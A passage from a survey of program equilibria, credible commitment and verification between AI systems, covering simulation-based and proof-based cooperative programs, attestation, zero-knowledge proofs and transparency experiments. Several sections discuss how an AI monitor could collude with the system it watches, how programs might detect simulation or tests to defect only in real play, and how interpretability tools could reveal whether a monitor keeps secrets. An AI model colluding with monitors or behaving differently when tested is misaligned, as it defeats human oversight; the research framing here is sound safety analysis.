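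Two such programs would simulate each other forever if they had no chance of cooperating straight away. That chance gives each level of simulation a probability *ε* of being the last, so the probability that a chain has at least *n* levels is (1 − *ε*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If *ε* is 0.1, a program runs nine nested simulations on average, and fifty or more in only about one game in 200.

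When the chain of simulations ends, the innermost program cooperates. Each program further out copies the move it simulated, so the two real programs cooperate every time, not just with probability *ε*. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here, the program copies the opponent's simulated move instead.

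The program deters defection only if *ε* is small enough. Suppose one player submits it and the other submits a program that always defects. The defector gets 5 with probability *ε* and 1 otherwise, so it averages 5*ε* + (1 − *ε*) = 1 + 4*ε*. This is no more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation as long as *ε* is at most one half.

A program that defects only now and then is harder to deter. Suppose it defects with probability *q* and makes a fresh random draw each time it runs. The simulation then reveals what it did on one draw, but not what it will do in the actual game. Oesterheld's program defects with probability (1 − *ε*)*q*, whether or not the other program is defecting at that moment. Working through the four possible outcomes gives the occasional defector an average of

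3 + (3*ε* − 1)*q* − (1 − *ε*)*q*².

When *q* is small, the last term hardly matters, and the defector gains if *ε* is more than one third. It gets 2 more in each game in which it defects, but loses 3 in each game in which it cooperates and its opponent defects, and there are about (1 − *ε*) times as many of those. With *ε* at 0.4, a program that always defects gets only 2.6, but one that defects in one game out of six gets about 3.02.

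If *ε* is at most one third, no value of *q* gives more than 3, so two copies of Oesterheld's program are an equilibrium. More complicated deviations do no better, because any program has some overall probability of defecting against this opponent, and that probability is the same in the simulation as in the game. If the simulation could use the same random draw as the game, it would reveal the program's actual action, and the limit on *ε* would return to one half.

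All this assumes that a program cannot detect when it is being simulated. A program that could would cooperate in every simulation, defect in the actual game and get a payoff of 5 each time.

### What simulation can sustain

Oesterheld's program does not extend easily to three players. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation can start two more, so the number of simulations can grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that when *ε* is below one half, the probability that the process ever stops is at most *ε*/(1 − *ε*), or one in nine when *ε* is 0.1.

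In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each program can avoid this problem by simulating one of the others at random and copying it. This works because defection punishes everyone at once, but it fails when punishment must target a particular player. A program that observes another defecting cannot determine whether that player defected first or was punishing someone else.

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by having each program fix the depth of its simulations in advance. The program reads through a sequence of random numbers until it reaches one below *ε*, and counts how many came before. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence, so that every simulated copy arrives at a lower count. It then chooses its action in the light of everything that happened in the simulations. The whole process resembles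 a repeated game in which each round has a probability *ε* of being the last. A simulated program can't tell how many rounds will follow, just as a player in such a game can't. (The programs also need to store their results. Otherwise they repeat the same simulations so often that the average running time is infinite when *ε* is small.)

How much these programs can achieve depends on whether they all read the same random sequence. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that do can, for a small enough *ε*, sustain any feasible payoffs that leave every player strictly above its floor. These include payoffs that require one lottery to settle everyone's actions, as the coin toss does in the fight-or-relinquish game. In the threat game, the theorem covers partial extortion but not full extortion or no extortion, since each leaves one player exactly at its floor.

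When each program has its own random numbers, the range is narrower, because an occasional defector is again hard to catch. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a trust game. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to Player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then be fair and return $4, or be greedy and keep everything:

| | Player 2 is fair | Player 2 is greedy |
|---|---|---|
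| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 4, 2 | 0, 6 |

Suppose Player 1's program simulates Player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulation is fair. If Player 2's program is greedy with probability *q*, Player 2 receives the money with probability 1 − *q* and keeps 2 + 4*q* of it on average. Player 2's expected payoff is (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*), which is 2.25 when *q* is one quarter and 2 when *q* is zero. Player 2 therefore does better by being greedy some of the time than by always being fair.

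Player 1 can prevent this by running two independent simulations and sending the money only if both are fair. Player 2's expected payoff is then (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*), which is never more than 2, so Player 2 can do no better than always being fair. The extra simulation is safe here because Player 2's program plays fair without running any simulations.

Taking more samples does not always help. In another example, three pirates share 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all of them cooperate. A pirate who defects can take 14. The other two can respond by defecting too, or they can both hire a lawyer to enforce a split of 9 each. Without shared randomness, one of them may detect a defection in simulation while the other does not, and hiring a lawyer has no effect if only one pirate does it. A pirate who defects three times out of four averages more than 10 however the others respond.

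Cooper and colleagues prove that no set of programs that relies only on simulation can make all three pirates cooperate reliably. Every such program simulates to some random depth, and it can detect only the defections that another program commits at a lower depth. To deter a pirate who defects only when its own depth is high, another pirate must usually simulate to an even greater depth. The same then applies to that pirate, and the depths cannot increase forever. Text comparison is less robust than simulation, but it does sustain full cooperation in this game.

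If each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, the full range of payoffs above the floors is again achievable, except those that need a shared lottery. An occasional defection then has the same effect on payoffs whatever the others are doing, so punishing it on the wrong occasion works equally well. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here does not have this form, because defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Mutual cooperation is still achievable, as the limit of one third on *ε* shows.

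### When different designers write the programs

A robust program should also cooperate with robust programs that work differently. Oesterheld examined this in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), which covers DupocBot, CIMCIC, his own simulation-based program and PrudentBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore defects against programs that cooperate with everybody, whereas DupocBot cooperates with them.

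The note concludes that any two of these four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium. For DupocBot and the simulation-based program, cooperation again follows from Löb's theorem. If there is a proof that the simulation-based program will cooperate, DupocBot finds it and cooperates. The simulation then shows cooperation, so the simulation-based program also cooperates, and the proof is correct.

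The conclusion holds only if *ε* is at most two thirds and one of PrudentBot's parameters stays within a related limit. The highest safe value of *ε* depends on the payoffs. By the calculation above, it is one third in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, and it would be two thirds if a player who defected against a cooperator got 4 instead of 5.

It is also less certain that PrudentBot belongs in the group when its proof budget is limited. To show that DupocBot would defect against a program that always defects, PrudentBot must prove that DupocBot's search would fail. The 2014 version had unlimited resources and could prove this in a stronger proof system. Duclaux and colleagues built a version with a limited budget. They found that when all the programs have the same budget, its results against DupocBot, CIMCIC and its own copy depend on the unsolved problem about short proofs. If the necessary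 proofs are too long, both sides defect in all three cases.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of competing programs in which those with above-average payoffs become more common. The eight programs included DupocBot, CupodBot and the two that ignore their opponent. All 1,000 populations, each starting from a random mixture, ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, usually alongside TitForTatBot and the program that always cooperates. When they added two programs, one of which cooperates with everything except DupocBot, the share of populations ending in full cooperation fell to 97.5 per cent. These results depend on which programs were included and on assumptions about the open cases, though under the opposite assumption 95.9 per cent of populations of the original eight still reached full cooperation.

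Cooperation between proof-based programs also depends on how easy their code is to analyse. If a program's code is too tangled for DupocBot to find a proof that it will cooperate, DupocBot defects, even if the program would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it gives designers a reason to write programs that others can verify. It is less encouraging for AI systems built from neural networks. Critch and colleagues suggest that any system able to reason about computation, derive beliefs from other beliefs and keep track of the resources those derivations use might behave like the programs in their theorems. This is a conjecture, since the theorems cover only programs that search for formal proofs.

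Robust cooperation is a danger for a safety scheme in which one AI system monitors another. Duclaux and colleagues treat collusion between the two systems as mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each is tempted to report the other. A developer could prevent collusion that depends on identical program texts by using two different models, but this would not prevent collusion between simulation-based programs if each system can run the other and act on the result.

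Critch and colleagues go further and question the use of Nash equilibrium in one-off games. Players can be in a Nash equilibrium only if each has some reason to expect the other's strategy, and in a game played once that usually means they have talked or otherwise come to understand each other. They ask why the players would not use the same understanding to show each other conditional commitments and reach (3, 3) instead of (1, 1). But predicting an action can take much less information than verifying a commitment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player needs to know only the other's payoffs to expect defection, but to cooperate safely it needs to inspect or run the program that will actually decide the other's action.

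## Commitments that are only partly visible

A player can cooperate safely if it can read or run its opponent's program and that program will determine the opponent's action. AI systems rarely have this kind of access. Duclaux and colleagues point out that one system may be able to question another without seeing its weights, the numbers in a neural network that determine its behavior. Or it may know little more than that the same company built both. How much commitment can achieve then depends on how reliable the available checks are and how many resources they take.

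### What a careful counterpart would check

Suppose the Threatener hands the Target a program that carries out the threat after any refusal. Before giving in, a careful Target would check that this is the Threatener's own program, that it will be the one to run after a refusal, and that nobody can stop or replace it before then. A player who relies on a promise to cooperate needs the same assurances. The available kinds of evidence differ in how much they provide:

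| Evidence | Is this the agent's program? | Will it be the one to run? | Is it safe from override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code or weights | Only with a further check | No evidence | No evidence |
| Hardware attestation | Yes, if the chip's key is secure | Shows what is loaded now | No, but a later check reveals a swap |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, for an answer already given | One answer at a time | No |
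| Smart contract | Yes | Yes, on the ledger | Largely, for assets the contract holds |
| Shared chain of thought | No | No | No |

Source code and weights are the fullest description of how a system would behave, but they don't prove which system is running, since a company could show a counterpart one set of weights and run another. Weights are also hard to interpret. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, argues that systems built with current methods could remain as opaque to one another as people are, or more so, since they would differ from each other more than people do. Greater intelligence may not help much. Leskelä notes that no human could use a snapshot of a salamander's brain to predict its next action, and that we mostly don't understand even the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. As of 2026, Duclaux and colleagues still list the gap between their small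 programs and large neural networks as a problem for future work.

Even a system that redesigned itself to be easy to read might not be trustworthy. Leskelä objects that it could have secretly changed its surroundings first, and that ruling this out would take a lot of resources. For example, a Threatener could present a perfectly readable device after arranging for an accomplice to switch it off.

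Hardware attestation helps establish which program is running. When a machine loads a program, its processor computes a short digest that would be different if anyone had altered the program. The processor signs the digest with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A counterpart who has inspected the program can compute its digest and compare the two. Processors with this function are already on sale, but the check depends on the manufacturer's honesty and on nobody extracting the key from the chip. The operator can also load a different program later. A counterpart who asks for a new signature will discover the swap, but that is of little use to a Target that has already given in. The evidence is stronger if only the attested program holds the key that authorises a payment, because a replacement could not make the payment.

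A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could publish a digest of its model's weights, keep the weights secret, and attach to each answer a proof that the model with this digest produced it. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reported that existing methods could handle networks the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with an overhead of 10 to 20 times the normal running time. Today's leading models are far larger. Each proof also covers only an answer already given, so it doesn't guarantee that the same model will produce the next one. A counterpart can address this by accepting only actions that come with a valid proof. For actions in the physical world, the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda suggests that research on physical zero-knowledge proofs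 might help verify that a robot's program controls which button it presses.

Smart contracts come closest to meeting all the requirements, because the computers that maintain the ledger both store the program and run it. But a contract controls only what is on the ledger, and the AI system that signs it normally runs elsewhere. Sun and colleagues also describe ways to exploit a contract without breaking it. Whoever orders the transactions can see pending ones, simulate their effects and insert a profitable transaction just before or after them. An attacker could also disrupt the network to prevent a rival's commitment from arriving in time. This could determine who commits first in the threat game, and therefore who gives in.

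According to Sun and colleagues, most deployed systems in 2023 relied on monitoring commitments and penalizing breaches, which requires less computation than proving in advance that a commitment will hold. This works badly when a breach can occasionally be worth far more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues mention a $20 million loss from such a mismatch.

A shared chain of thought is text that a system has written, not the program that decides its action. It could still be a useful signal if a system that planned to defect found it hard to write convincing reasoning that ended in cooperation. But in September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's chain of thought had become harder to monitor. A counterpart is in a worse position than the developer, since it may see only the reasoning the model's operator decides to share.

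AI systems might also be able to make credible commitments without inspecting each other. Leskelä considers an arbitrator, a much more capable system that several AI systems build together so that none of them can secretly bias it. It would verify commitments but not punish anyone, and running it might take more resources than the agreements were worth. Intermediaries would take fewer resources. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have dealt with each other before, A and C can reach an agreement through B.

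Another possibility is a device so simple that anyone can see how it works. Leskelä's example is the nuclear control system that the Soviet Union is thought to have built, which could trigger retaliation from sensor readings with minimal human involvement. Simple devices can't express complicated agreements, and they respond badly to events their designers didn't foresee. Leskelä notes that weather anomalies have nearly caused mistaken launches of nuclear weapons.

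Leskelä concludes that threats may be harder to make credible than promises, except through simple devices. Both sides of a trade have a reason to help with verification, but the target of a threat does not. In the threat game, a Target known to ignore all evidence of a device would get 4 instead of 2, because the Threatener would have no reason to install one. The Target needs a way to keep to this policy, since it would lose 4 by refusing a Threatener that had installed a device anyway.

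### When the follower may misread the first move

Verification that is almost certain may seem almost as good as certainty. In *Commitment and Observability in Games*, the economist Kyle Bagwell showed that this need not be so. Models of commitment usually assume both that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell kept the order of moves but made the observation slightly unreliable. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs of his example, with the leader's first:

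| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower's best reply is to match the leader. C gives the leader 1 more than S whatever the follower does, so if both choose at the same time, both play C and get 4. If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, the leader can commit to S. The follower replies with S, and the leader gets 5.

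Suppose that the follower sees the wrong move one time in a hundred. If the leader were certain to play S in equilibrium, the follower would assume it had misread the move whenever it saw C, and would still play S. But the leader gets 6 by playing C against a follower that always plays S, so it would switch. If the leader is certain to play C, the follower likewise ignores what it sees and plays C, and the leader does best by playing C. This is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and the leader loses its advantage. The same holds for any chance of error, however small.

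It depends on the leader being completely predictable. van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, in which the players randomise, and that it comes close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. With an error rate of one in a hundred, the game has three equilibria in total:

| Chance that the leader plays S | Follower's reply when it sees S | Follower's reply when it sees C | Leader's expected payoff |
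|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | 4 |
| 1% | S 51% of the time | C | 4.01 |
| 99% | S | S 49% of the time | 4.99 |

In the last of these, the leader occasionally plays C, so the follower has a reason to respond to what it sees. When the follower sees C, either the leader played S and was misread (99 per cent times 1 per cent) or it played C and was read correctly (1 per cent times 99 per cent). These are equally likely, so the follower is willing to randomise. The follower plays C often enough that the leader would gain nothing by playing C more often.

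In general, if the follower misreads the move with probability *ε*, the leader plays S with probability 1 − *ε*. On seeing C, the follower plays S with probability (1 − 4*ε*)/(2 − 4*ε*). This expression is negative when *ε* is just above one quarter, so the equilibrium no longer exists once accuracy falls below 75 per cent. The follower's reply then depends too little on the leader's move to make up for the 1 unit of payoff that the leader loses by playing S. At exactly 75 per cent, the leader's expected payoff is still 4.5. Turocy found the same limit by computing all the equilibria at each level of accuracy.

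The remaining question is which equilibrium players would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens developed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the one near the Stackelberg outcome. Schlag (2001) applied a wide variety of learning and evolutionary processes to the noisy game and reports that almost all of them allow the equilibrium in which the first mover has no advantage. For games with more players, *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that when the noise is small, the noisy game nearly always has equilibria close to at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise. The exceptions are games whose payoffs happen to coincide in special ways.

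*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested the question on economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin, using different payoffs with the same structure. Each of three groups had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds with a new opponent each time. In two groups, the players drew numbered chips from an urn to decide whether the follower would see the wrong move.

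| Chance of error | Leaders playing S in round 1 | Leaders playing S in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

More leaders in the noisy groups played S as they gained experience. If noise destroyed the leader's advantage, they should have learned to play C instead. (Huck and Müller suspect that some leaders in the group without noise switched to C out of boredom.) The first round at 10 per cent does suggest that obvious noise discourages commitment at the start. Five rounds with students are limited evidence about AI systems, but the results favour van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium over Bagwell's.

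For AI systems, Bagwell's argument implies that a perfect reputation can weaken a commitment. If everyone is certain that a company always runs the program it has announced, a counterpart will dismiss a failed attestation as a technical fault, so the company could switch programs without consequences.

### Paying to look

Checking a commitment also takes resources. *The Fragility of Commitment* reports that, in many standard games, if observing the leader's action reduces the follower's payoff even slightly, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower could not observe the action at all. The reasoning resembles Bagwell's. If the follower is sure of the leader's move, it will not spend resources observing it, and the leader then has no reason to keep its commitment. Commitment regains its value in models where players make mistakes.

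In a game with only a few possible actions, randomising can also restore the leader's advantage. Suppose the follower in Bagwell's example can see the leader's move perfectly for a fee of 0.1. In one equilibrium, the leader plays S nine times out of ten, and the follower pays to look half the time and otherwise plays S. The fee exactly equals the value of the information to the follower, because looking raises its payoff by 1 the one time in ten that the leader plays C. The leader gets 5 from playing S, and it also averages 5 from playing C, since it gets 6 if the follower doesn't look and 4 if it does. So the leader keeps its full advantage even though the follower checks only half the time.

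One AI system could look at another by running a copy of it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other before acting. Only one player needs access to the other, unlike with the simulation-based programs of the previous section, so nested simulations can't go on forever.

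In the trust game from the previous section, Player 2 would keep all the doubled money without simulation, so Player 1 keeps its $3 and Player 2 gets nothing. Now suppose Player 1 can pay $0.30 to simulate Player 2's program and learn in advance what it will do, including the result of any random choice. Player 1 then sends the money if Player 2 will be fair and keeps it otherwise.

In one equilibrium of this game, Player 2 is greedy one time in ten. Player 1 simulates two times out of three and otherwise sends the money without checking. Neither can do better:

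- **Player 1** saves $3 by simulating in the one case out of ten where Player 2 is greedy, which on average exactly pays for the simulation. It expects $3.60, compared with $3 if it kept the money.
- **Player 2** gets $2 by being fair. By being greedy it gets $6 one time in three and otherwise nothing, which also averages $2.

Both players do better than without simulation, and Player 1 loses its money in only one game out of thirty. A lower price makes cheating rarer, because Player 2's chance of being greedy in this equilibrium is one third of the price in dollars. If a simulation costs more than $0.75, Player 1 prefers to keep its money. The equilibrium without trust also exists at every positive price, since Player 1 gains nothing by paying to simulate a player that is certain to be greedy.

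The ability to simulate can also hurt both players. Suppose Player 2 can store goods in one of two warehouses and trade with Player 1 from there, in which case each gains 2. Player 1 could instead rob a warehouse. If it picks the right one, it gains 3 and Player 2 loses 3, but if it picks the wrong one, it loses 3. When Player 1 has to guess, it would gain nothing on average from robbery, so it trades.

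Simulating would reduce Player 1's payoff by 0.1 but reveal the location, so if Player 2 always traded, Player 1 would gain by simulating and then robbing it. Player 2 must therefore trade no more than one time in ten, so that simulation is barely worthwhile. Player 1's expected payoff is then at most 0.2 and Player 2's is zero, although both got 2 when simulation was impossible. Player 1 would benefit from being able to prove that it cannot simulate. The inspectors in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example created the same difficulty, because they would have discovered Country B's weak point along with its strength.

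### Knowing only how alike two programs are

Players can avoid revealing their secrets if each learns only a summary of the other's program. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study a very short summary in *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium*. As Duclaux and colleagues describe these games, each program receives a single number measuring how similar the two programs are and uses it to choose an action, possibly at random. A similarity-based equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players submit such programs.

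In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program could cooperate when the number measuring the two programs' similarity is above some threshold and otherwise defect. If both players submit this program, both get 3, provided that both programs see the same number and that two copies always score above the threshold. A program that always defects may also score above the threshold by mistake. As with Oesterheld's simulation-based program, which sometimes cooperates without checking, constant defection gains nothing as long as the chance of such a mistake is at most one half.

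Programs that defect only occasionally are harder to deter, as they were for simulation. Suppose a program defects with probability *q* when the number is high, and that its chance of counting as similar falls to 1 − *kq*. Here *k* measures how strongly the similarity score reacts to defection. The program's owner expects

1 + (1 − *kq*)(2 + 2*q*).

When *k* is at least 1, the expected payoff is never more than 3. Each extra percentage point of defection then lowers the chance of counting as similar by at least one percentage point. When *k* is 0.8, a program that always defects would get 1.8, but one that defects one time in eight would count as similar nine times out of ten and get 3.025.

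The quality of the measure therefore matters more than the fact that it is a single number. Comparing code could miss a one-character change that turns cooperation into defection, and comparing behaviour on test cases could miss a program that defects only in other cases. However, an intermediary could compute the number without showing either side the other's weights, and researchers have begun to test such signals on language models.

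Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a different reason for similar systems to cooperate. An AI system playing against a copy of itself might reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, so the real options are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This argument holds under evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one would expect after learning that one had taken it. It fails under causal decision theory, because one copy's choice does not cause the other's. Players in a similarity-based equilibrium do not have to settle this dispute, because they choose programs, and submitting a different program changes the number and so causes the opponent to respond differently.

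### Acting on a belief about the opponent

Duclaux and colleagues propose a more general model, in which each program receives a belief about its opponent. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief results from each actual program. For instance, if the opponent submits DupocBot, the map might produce a belief that assigns 70 per cent probability to DupocBot and 30 per cent to CupodBot.

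Any program that responds to a known opponent can be adapted to this setting. The adapted version adds up the probabilities of the programs on the list with which the original would cooperate. It cooperates if the total is at least a number *α*, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution. If the total is 0.7, a program cooperates with a caution of 0.6 but defects with a caution of 0.8. DupocBot loses its guarantee against exploitation when adapted, because its actual opponent may not be one of the programs that it has proved will cooperate.

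At one extreme, the map produces the same belief for every program, so players learn nothing about each other's programs and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game. At the other, the belief always identifies the opponent's program with certainty, and the model becomes an ordinary program game with full transparency. Every pure-strategy equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so mutual defection is always an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

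Partial information about an opponent's program can make no difference to the outcome. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that takes any action it likes but leaves the opponent's belief unchanged. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria without randomisation lead to exactly the same outcomes as in the base game. Because such a replacement does not alter the opponent's belief, it does not alter the opponent's action either. Each player can therefore deviate as freely as in the base game, so an outcome is stable only if it was already stable there.

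The theorem explains why testing may fail to support cooperation. If a player sees only how the other's program behaves on certain test cases, the program can do anything in other cases without being noticed. Tests deter cheating only if the program cannot distinguish them from real interactions. Duclaux and colleagues link this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise that they are being tested.

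### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues measured the effect of transparency using the eight programs from their population simulations. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Each belief about the opponent's program gave more probability to programs closer to the actual one. In one set of experiments, the distance between two programs was the number of opponents against which they acted differently. In the other, it depended on how many edits would turn the structure of one program's code into that of the other.

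Duclaux and colleagues defined the level of transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, or three yes-or-no answers, so a transparency of 0.5 corresponds to 1.5 bits. The experiments combined transparency levels from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, with nine levels of caution. For each combination, the researchers computed all the equilibria. They also repeated the population simulations to see which equilibrium would emerge.

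Full cooperation appeared suddenly. With caution at 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 consisted of mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. The lowest transparency that allowed full cooperation rose with caution:

| Caution | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
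| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Above these thresholds, every population ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges when beliefs were based on behaviour. In those ranges, the mix of programs kept changing, and about a fifth of encounters ended in mutual cooperation.

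At the lowest caution in the table, the programs needed only about a fifth of a bit of transparency to cooperate when beliefs were based on code. Cooperation required less transparency with beliefs based on code up to a caution of 0.7, but with beliefs based on behaviour at 0.8 and 0.9. How much a player knows is therefore not enough to predict whether it can cooperate.

The precise thresholds depend on several choices, including an assumed answer to the unsolved problem about short proofs. Under the opposite answer, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution cooperation also appears in isolated ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

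A more serious limitation is that a deviating player could choose only from the eight programs. None of them would defect in DupocBot's place while producing the same belief. Training a neural network could produce such an imitator, and if every program had one for every situation, the theorem on undetectable deviations would leave only mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues also have not proved that more transparency always allows more cooperation, because changing the information available to programs also changes how they act.

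### When cooperation is collusion

Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about too much cooperation. They treat collusion between AI systems as mutual cooperation, so the transparency that allows cooperation in the experiments also allows a monitor to collude with the system it watches.

They suggest that the designer control what the systems can learn about each other. They expect more transparency to lead to more collusion among leading language models as well, but their experiments do not test this. If the sharp thresholds carried over, a small leak of information could have no effect in one scheme but undermine another. A designer might also not know how cautious the systems were, and so could not tell how much information was safe.

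People can learn about AI systems without letting the systems learn about each other. For example, a developer could study a monitor's weights without giving the monitored system access to them. But human oversight can still conflict with limiting what the systems know about each other. Duclaux and colleagues expect that tools for interpreting a network's internal computations could identify the features that let other agents predict its behaviour. People could use such tools for oversight, but an AI system with access could use them to find out whether its monitor would keep a secret. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs carry the same risk, since a system that can prove to a trading partner which program it runs can also prove it to a monitor.

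## Agents that keep to plans without a device

Two AI systems without access to contracts, attestations or proofs might still keep a bargain if each does what it planned to do. Some philosophers argue that a rational agent can keep to its plans in this way. Theorists have also defined solution concepts for players whose choices are linked even though nothing binds them.

A trust game shows what such an agent could gain. Peter can trust Mary or keep to himself, and if he trusts her, she can repay him or betray him. With Peter's payoff first, the game can end in three ways:

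- Peter keeps to himself: 1, 1.
- Peter trusts Mary and she repays him: 2, 2.
- Peter trusts Mary and she betrays him: 0, 3.

If Peter trusts Mary, she gets 3 by betraying him and 2 by repaying him, so by backward induction she betrays him. Peter expects this and doesn't trust her. Both then get 1, though each would get 2 if he trusted her and she repaid him. A penalty of slightly more than 1 for betrayal would make repaying him the better choice for Mary, but suppose that she has no way to impose one on herself.

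### Choosing a plan once

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that Mary does not need a penalty. A straightforward maximiser takes whichever action benefits them most at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others who are disposed to keep them too. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, separates two steps in the argument. The first is that it is rational to acquire this disposition, because people who have it do better in their dealings with each other. The second is that it is rational to act on the disposition once acquired.

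In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen (2009) connects Gauthier's thesis with his own idea of resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out, even if another action would later give it a better outcome. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want later and considers only plans that it expects to follow. A sophisticated Mary can't plan to repay Peter, because she expects to betray him when the time comes.

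Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, applies a similar idea to information. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which specifies a response to each thing it might observe. It judges the policy by what it believed before observing anything. If Mary is updateless, then after seeing that Peter has trusted her, she still follows the policy that was best according to her earlier beliefs.

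Subgame perfection does not describe such agents because it requires every plan to be optimal at every point in the tree, counting only the payoffs still to come. At Mary's turn, betrayal gives her 3 and repayment gives her 2, so subgame perfection requires her to betray Peter. But at the outset, if Peter can foresee her plan, she gets 2 by planning to repay him and only 1 by planning to betray him.

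The second comparison depends on Peter's foresight. If he decided by tossing a coin, Mary would get 1.5 on average by planning to repay him and 2 by planning to betray him, so an updateless Mary would plan to betray him. Choosing a policy in advance therefore makes her trustworthy only if the policy influences, or is at least linked to, what Peter does.

### Outcomes that survive being foreseen

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) builds a solution concept on this link. It starts from Newcomb's problem, in which a person may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it foresaw that the person would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Two-boxers reason that the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always yields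 $1,000 more. One-boxers reason that if they took both, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty.

Subgame perfection treats Mary as a two-boxer because it assumes that Peter's earlier move would have been the same whatever she chose afterwards. Fourny and colleagues drop this assumption. They claim that Peter would have acted differently if Mary had been going to choose differently, but not that her choice causes anything in the past.

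A perfect prediction equilibrium is a path through the game tree that the players would still follow if everyone knew in advance that it would be the outcome. Two principles identify it. The first discards an outcome if a player on the way to it, foreseeing it, could switch to a move that guaranteed something better. The second has a player choose a move if every remaining outcome after it is better for that player than every remaining outcome elsewhere. In the trust game, the reasoning goes like this:

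1. Suppose everyone knew that Mary would betray Peter. He would get 0 by trusting her and could guarantee himself 1 by keeping to himself, so he would not trust her. The prediction would defeat itself, so betrayal drops out.
2. Peter now has a choice between 1 and 2, and he trusts Mary.
3. Only repayment is left for Mary, and both get 2.

Fourny and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such equilibrium in every finite game in which players see all earlier moves, nothing happens by chance and nobody is indifferent between two outcomes. It is also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. For games with simultaneous moves, *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) states that the corresponding concept selects at most one outcome, and in some games none. *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*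 (2018) notes that the players don't have to be perfect predictors, as long as they believe that they all are.

The difference from subgame perfection can be large. Suppose a referee puts dollars on a table one at a time, up to five, and Peter and Mary take turns either to take the pile and end the game or to leave it to grow. Subgame perfection has Peter take the first dollar. Perfect predictors leave the pile until it reaches five, and Peter takes it then. (In the version that Fourny and colleagues solve, the other player also gets something, which increases as the game goes on.)

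This game also shows a difficulty with backward induction. To justify taking the first dollar, Peter has to consider what Mary would do if he left it. But leaving it would already violate backward induction, so it is unclear why Mary should still expect him to follow it later. Perfect prediction equilibrium avoids this difficulty because it requires no assumptions about choices the players never reach.

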